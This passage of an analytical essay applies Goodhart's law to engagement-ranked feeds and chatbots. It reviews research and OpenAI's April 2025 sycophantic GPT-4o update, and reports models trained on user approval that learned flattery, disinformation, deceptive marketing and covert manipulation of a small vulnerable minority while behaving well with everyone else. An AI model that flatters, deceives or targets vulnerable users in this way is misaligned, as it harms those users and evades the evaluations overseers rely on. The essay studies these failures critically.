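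A feed that demotes hoaxes and slurs has a good claim to First Amendment protection, because it reflects the company's judgement about what people should see. The claim is weaker for a feed that only adds up predicted comments and shares, which companies have described for years as a reflection of what users want. If the courts accept this distinction, American legislators will have the most freedom to regulate feeds that rank by engagement alone. The distinction may also give platforms a legal reason to add editorial standards, which is roughly what Facebook's employees had been asking for.

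## Why maximising a proxy fails, in theory and in chatbots

Most of these laws leave companies free to maximise comments, shares or watch time. Theorists have worked out conditions under which maximising such a proxy eventually hurts the people it is meant to serve. Chatbots raise the same problem, because their developers also train them on what users approve of. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter its users.

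### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a breakdown in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimising the proxy. It distinguishes four variants, which often occur together.

In the regressional variant, which affects every imperfect proxy, the proxy equals the goal plus random error. Picking the posts with the highest scores tends to pick those whose errors raised their scores, so the top of a feed contains many posts whose chance of a comment the model has overestimated. Suppose that value and error are independent, follow normal distributions and vary equally from post to post. A post that scores 10 points above the mean is then, on average, only 5 points better than the mean. Ranking by score still helps, but the gain in value is half the gain in score.

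In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. A few comments may show that friends are interested, but 16,000 comments under a BuzzFeed post about white people showed that readers were quarrelling. In the causal variant, a company raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal, as when Facebook sent more notifications and got more visits for a while without improving any post. In the adversarial variant, other people exploit the proxy for their own aims, as publishers and political parties did when they adapted their posts to MSI. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of this the cobra effect, after a possibly invented story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

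The variants need different remedies. More data would reduce the random error in predictions of comments, but it would not stop publishers from writing posts to start arguments.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the proxy further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between proxy and goal occur. If such gaps are common enough (a "long tail"), optimising the proxy can work against the goal. Facebook's ranking in 2019 may be an example of the strong form, because a few posts scored millions of times as much as the average one and can hardly have been worth that much more to anyone.

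### When longer sessions make users worse off

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that wants to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They leave out the profit motive, a common explanation for bad feeds. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because the guests keep eating, although some of the guests would rather the host took the bowl away.

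In the model, a user has impulses and considered wishes, and the considered wishes define the user's welfare. After each post, there is a probability p that the user continues to the next one on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise, the user's considered self decides whether to stay. After each post, the considered self remains interested with probability q, and while the interest lasts, each post is worth v on average. Each post also takes time that would be worth W to the user if spent on something else.

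Interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) posts on average. The user then scrolls on impulse through another p/(1 − p) posts, which bring no benefit and cost W each. This gives two formulas:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A user who foresees negative welfare stays away, so both quantities are zero. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The user then wants to see five posts, which are worth 10 points after subtracting the value of the time spent. The table shows what happens when the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

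| Moreishness (p) | Posts per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Session length peaks at 15 posts, when p is about 0.91, and welfare is then exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that welfare is always zero at this peak when only moreishness varies. The platform's engagement figures climb steadily until the user suddenly quits.

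Longer sessions can also be good for the user. If p stays at zero and q rises from 0.8 to 8/9, the user also sees nine posts, but they are worth 18 points instead of 6. A platform that records only session length can't tell these two cases apart.

Kleinberg and colleagues then prove that when the feed with the most engagement differs from the feed with the most welfare, the more engaging feed must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer with less valuable posts, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement does little harm. Suppose that p never exceeds 0.1, v stays within 0.1 of 3, and the best possible feed holds people for five posts. By their formula, the most engaging feed then leaves the user worse off by at most about 1.3 points out of roughly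 10.

Real feeds may break several of the model's assumptions. The model assumes that users know how a visit will turn out on average, but people who underestimate their own impulses would keep visiting when it makes them worse off, so their welfare could fall below zero. The model also draws every post from the same distribution, whereas a ranked feed shows the posts predicted to do best first. It assumes that past scrolling doesn't change what people want, an assumption that formal models of addiction don't make. It also covers only the user's own welfare, though someone might enjoy spreading a rumour that harms other people.

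Platforms also have data that the model leaves out, such as how often people return. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors would suggest rising moreishness. Platforms could also ask people how they feel after short and long visits and compare the answers, because if impulse outlasts interest (p greater than q), satisfaction must eventually fall as sessions get longer. This needs far fewer answers than predicting a rating for every post.

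### What happens to the things a proxy omits

A company may also care about things that no single user experiences, such as the health of a community. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a designer who values several attributes but gives a machine a proxy that counts only some of them. One example is a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They put only the first two in the proxy because these are easier to measure. As the machine optimises the proxy, total value rises at first and later falls. The same happens when the proxy contains any other pair of the four attributes.

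The model assumes that more of each attribute is always better and that a limited resource, such as users' attention, constrains all of them together. It also assumes that the machine increases the proxy as far as it can.

A smaller example with two attributes, engagement (E) and community well-being (C), shows the mechanism. Total value is E + C, but the proxy is E alone. C + E²/10 can't exceed a budget of 10 units, so each extra unit of engagement uses up more of the budget than the last.

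| Engagement (the proxy) | Community well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 15 | −12.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |

Optimising engagement raises the total until engagement reaches 5. After that, each further unit reduces well-being by more than one unit, so the total falls even as engagement rises. How bad things get depends on how far well-being can fall. If it can't go below zero, the machine has to stop at 10 units of engagement, and the total is back where it began. If well-being can fall to −30, the machine will keep raising engagement until it does.

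Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. If two conditions hold, optimising any incomplete proxy, by any method, eventually pushes total value below any given level. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which is typical when benefits diminish and costs rise. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can get bad enough for this to happen.

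They also examine two remedies. The first is to make the machine keep every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But somebody then has to measure the things that were too hard to include in the proxy. The second is to keep revising the proxy so that it always counts whatever matters most at the time. In the example, people would replace engagement with well-being once engagement reached 5. This works if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and if it sacrifices omitted attributes only when doing so raises the proxy. Facebook did revise its weights, but it took three years to cut the angry reaction's weight to zero.

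That cut apparently reduced misinformation without making people less active, which also suggests that a feed need not be at the limit of its budget. The proxy in a real feed also reflects some of what it omits, because people who find a community unpleasant may comment less or leave. I read the theorem as a warning about pursuing one fixed proxy without limit. It is less useful for predicting what happens when a company stops to check the effects.

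### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI shapes ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The total reward plays much the same role as a feed's ranking score.

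In an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened its primary reward signal. The primary signal had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

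Adding a new signal can change which answer training favours, even if nobody means to weaken the old one. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, the candid answer wins. If thumbs-up ratings make up a quarter of the total, the candid answer gets 0.65 and the flattering one 0.675, so training favours flattery. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

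OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that it didn't want this behaviour. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Those tests used signals such as thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly measured the same approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to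 the test results and released the update.

OpenAI has since promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It is also adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. Its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with answers that people regret later, but it may not help when someone remains grateful for bad advice, much as YouTube's flat-earth viewers may be very satisfied with what they watch.

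The case is strong evidence that A/B tests can miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence about its cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, gave no measurements, and didn't report a test that removed only the thumbs signal. It also said ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases.

### Approval as a training signal

Other developers have also had trouble with thumbs-up clicks. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chatbots that a company trained for engagement while people were using them. The developers built one model to predict thumbs-up clicks and another to predict whether the user would continue the conversation. Both models agreed well with the main reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer, but the developers found them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users often click thumbs-up at the end of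 a conversation, while exchanging thanks and good wishes, so the thumbs-up model learned to reward flattery. Users are also more likely to click it after a full answer than after a clarifying question, so the model came to favour long answers over useful questions.

An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), had described how a reward model may treat length as a sign of quality if informative answers tend to be longer. Selecting answers by the model's scores then produces longer answers that are no better. In one version of the *CharacterFlywheel* chatbots, answers won more than 70 per cent of comparisons according to the reward model, but real users' engagement fell. The developers now use the predicted clicks only as an extra score when choosing among finished answers.

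*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a more general explanation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The paper describes a mechanism by which flaws in those judgements lead a model to favour agreement over accuracy. It also notes that sycophancy often increases at this stage of training, which is meant to make models behave better.

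Training on approval can also teach a model to treat some people worse than others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Two per cent of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be 10 million people, but manipulating them would barely change an average over all conversations.

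For this to happen, the model needs clues about who is vulnerable. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) compares this case with one where users' wish for validation is hidden, as it normally is when developers train a chatbot to be empathetic. Some of the users are at fault in what they describe and want the chatbot to take their side. When the clues were visible, the model again learned to target vulnerable users. Without them, it could not single anyone out and became readier to endorse everybody. This broader sycophancy is at least easier to find, because any tester can encounter it.

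### Writing posts for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models compete for an audience, using two small models with public weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the social media task, a model wrote competing posts about a news article. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 readers with different personalities, who each gave their thoughts on the posts and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the posts that most readers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the readers' thoughts. They used 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 for testing, and had GPT-4o check the test posts for disinformation.

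| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Disinformation before | Disinformation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred posts | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Qwen, preferred posts and readers' thoughts | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, preferred posts | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Llama, preferred posts and readers' thoughts | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled, despite instructions to stay truthful. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. But Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate, so competing for readers doesn't always increase disinformation. Even after training, Qwen's rate of disinformation was below Llama's.

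The researchers ran similar contests for sales pitches and election messages. Across all three tasks, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained and an untrained model. The exceptions were Llama's two results on disinformation in news posts. Many of the increases are small in absolute terms. If El and Zou checked one pitch per product, the number of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15, while its win rate improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With so small a gain, this looks less like a trade of honesty for success than the title suggests. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods.

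Real people judged only the sales pitches. They preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent, so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to simulated customers. Nobody has shown a similar gain with real people for the social media posts, where disinformation increased most.

### Chatbots trained to bring people back

Results from two deployed chatbots are more favourable. *SAGE* (2026) describes eight rounds of changes to the instructions of Ash, a mental health chatbot, meant to get more users to return the next day. In each round, the developers tested several versions for about 48 hours and kept the best. The measured gains add up to 29.4 per cent, but the company's separate product figures improved by only 13.7 per cent over the same period.

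The difference is a case of regressional Goodhart. A version can win a short test because it is better or because it was lucky, so the winners' measured gains are, on average, larger than their real ones. The developers recognised this and published a lower, adjusted estimate, which agreed with the product figures. A feed team that launches dozens of winning experiments a year and adds up their gains would make the same error unless it had a holdout group.

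*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week A/B test with about 6,700 users in each group. The trained chatbot raised the share of users who came back after a day by 2.2 percentage points and after a week by 2.6 points, while the time people spent in conversation stayed the same. This combination is encouraging under Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which people return when they expect a visit to be worthwhile and more impulsive use makes sessions longer.

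In offline tests, the developers' method increased users' appreciation and agreement and reduced disagreement. These results don't prove that users were better off, because they could come from a more flattering chatbot as well as a better one. ChatGPT's users also liked the April update, at least at first.

### Where chatbots differ from feeds

Feeds and chatbots are similar optimisation problems. Both combine several weighted signals, rely on reactions people give in the moment, and go through A/B tests that measure much the same reactions. But a feed chooses among posts people have already written, and influences what they write next by showing some posts to more people, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers, which training changes directly.

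This affects how fast things can go wrong. Facebook's points for comments could make politics nastier only if party staff noticed what worked and did more of it, and Facebook heard about this from the parties more than a year later. OpenAI's update changed ChatGPT's manner for everyone in two days.

It also makes the failure of a chatbot easier to catch and to undo. A new model gives its test users the same kind of answers it will later give everyone, so even a small test includes the whole change, whereas a small test of a feed can't show how publishers will adapt. OpenAI's testers were already using the flattering model and lacked only a way to measure flattery. Once the company recognised the problem, it could restore the old model in about a day. Facebook could have restored its old weights just as quickly, but that wouldn't have immediately undone the habits publishers had formed.

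On the other hand, a chatbot can write an answer for one person, who may be the only one who ever reads it, while a feed can only show posts that have already been written. Other readers can't object to the chatbot's answer, as they might in the comments on a public post. This would make Williams and Carroll's models, which manipulated only vulnerable users, hard to catch.

The distinction gets weaker when language models write the posts that a feed ranks, as in El and Zou's experiment. The model takes the place of the publisher, and a training run can do what took party staff months of trial and error. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded adversarial effects because its models weren't powerful enough to manipulate their own proxy. In 2024, Williams and Carroll's models did manipulate their proxy, in experiments with simulated users.
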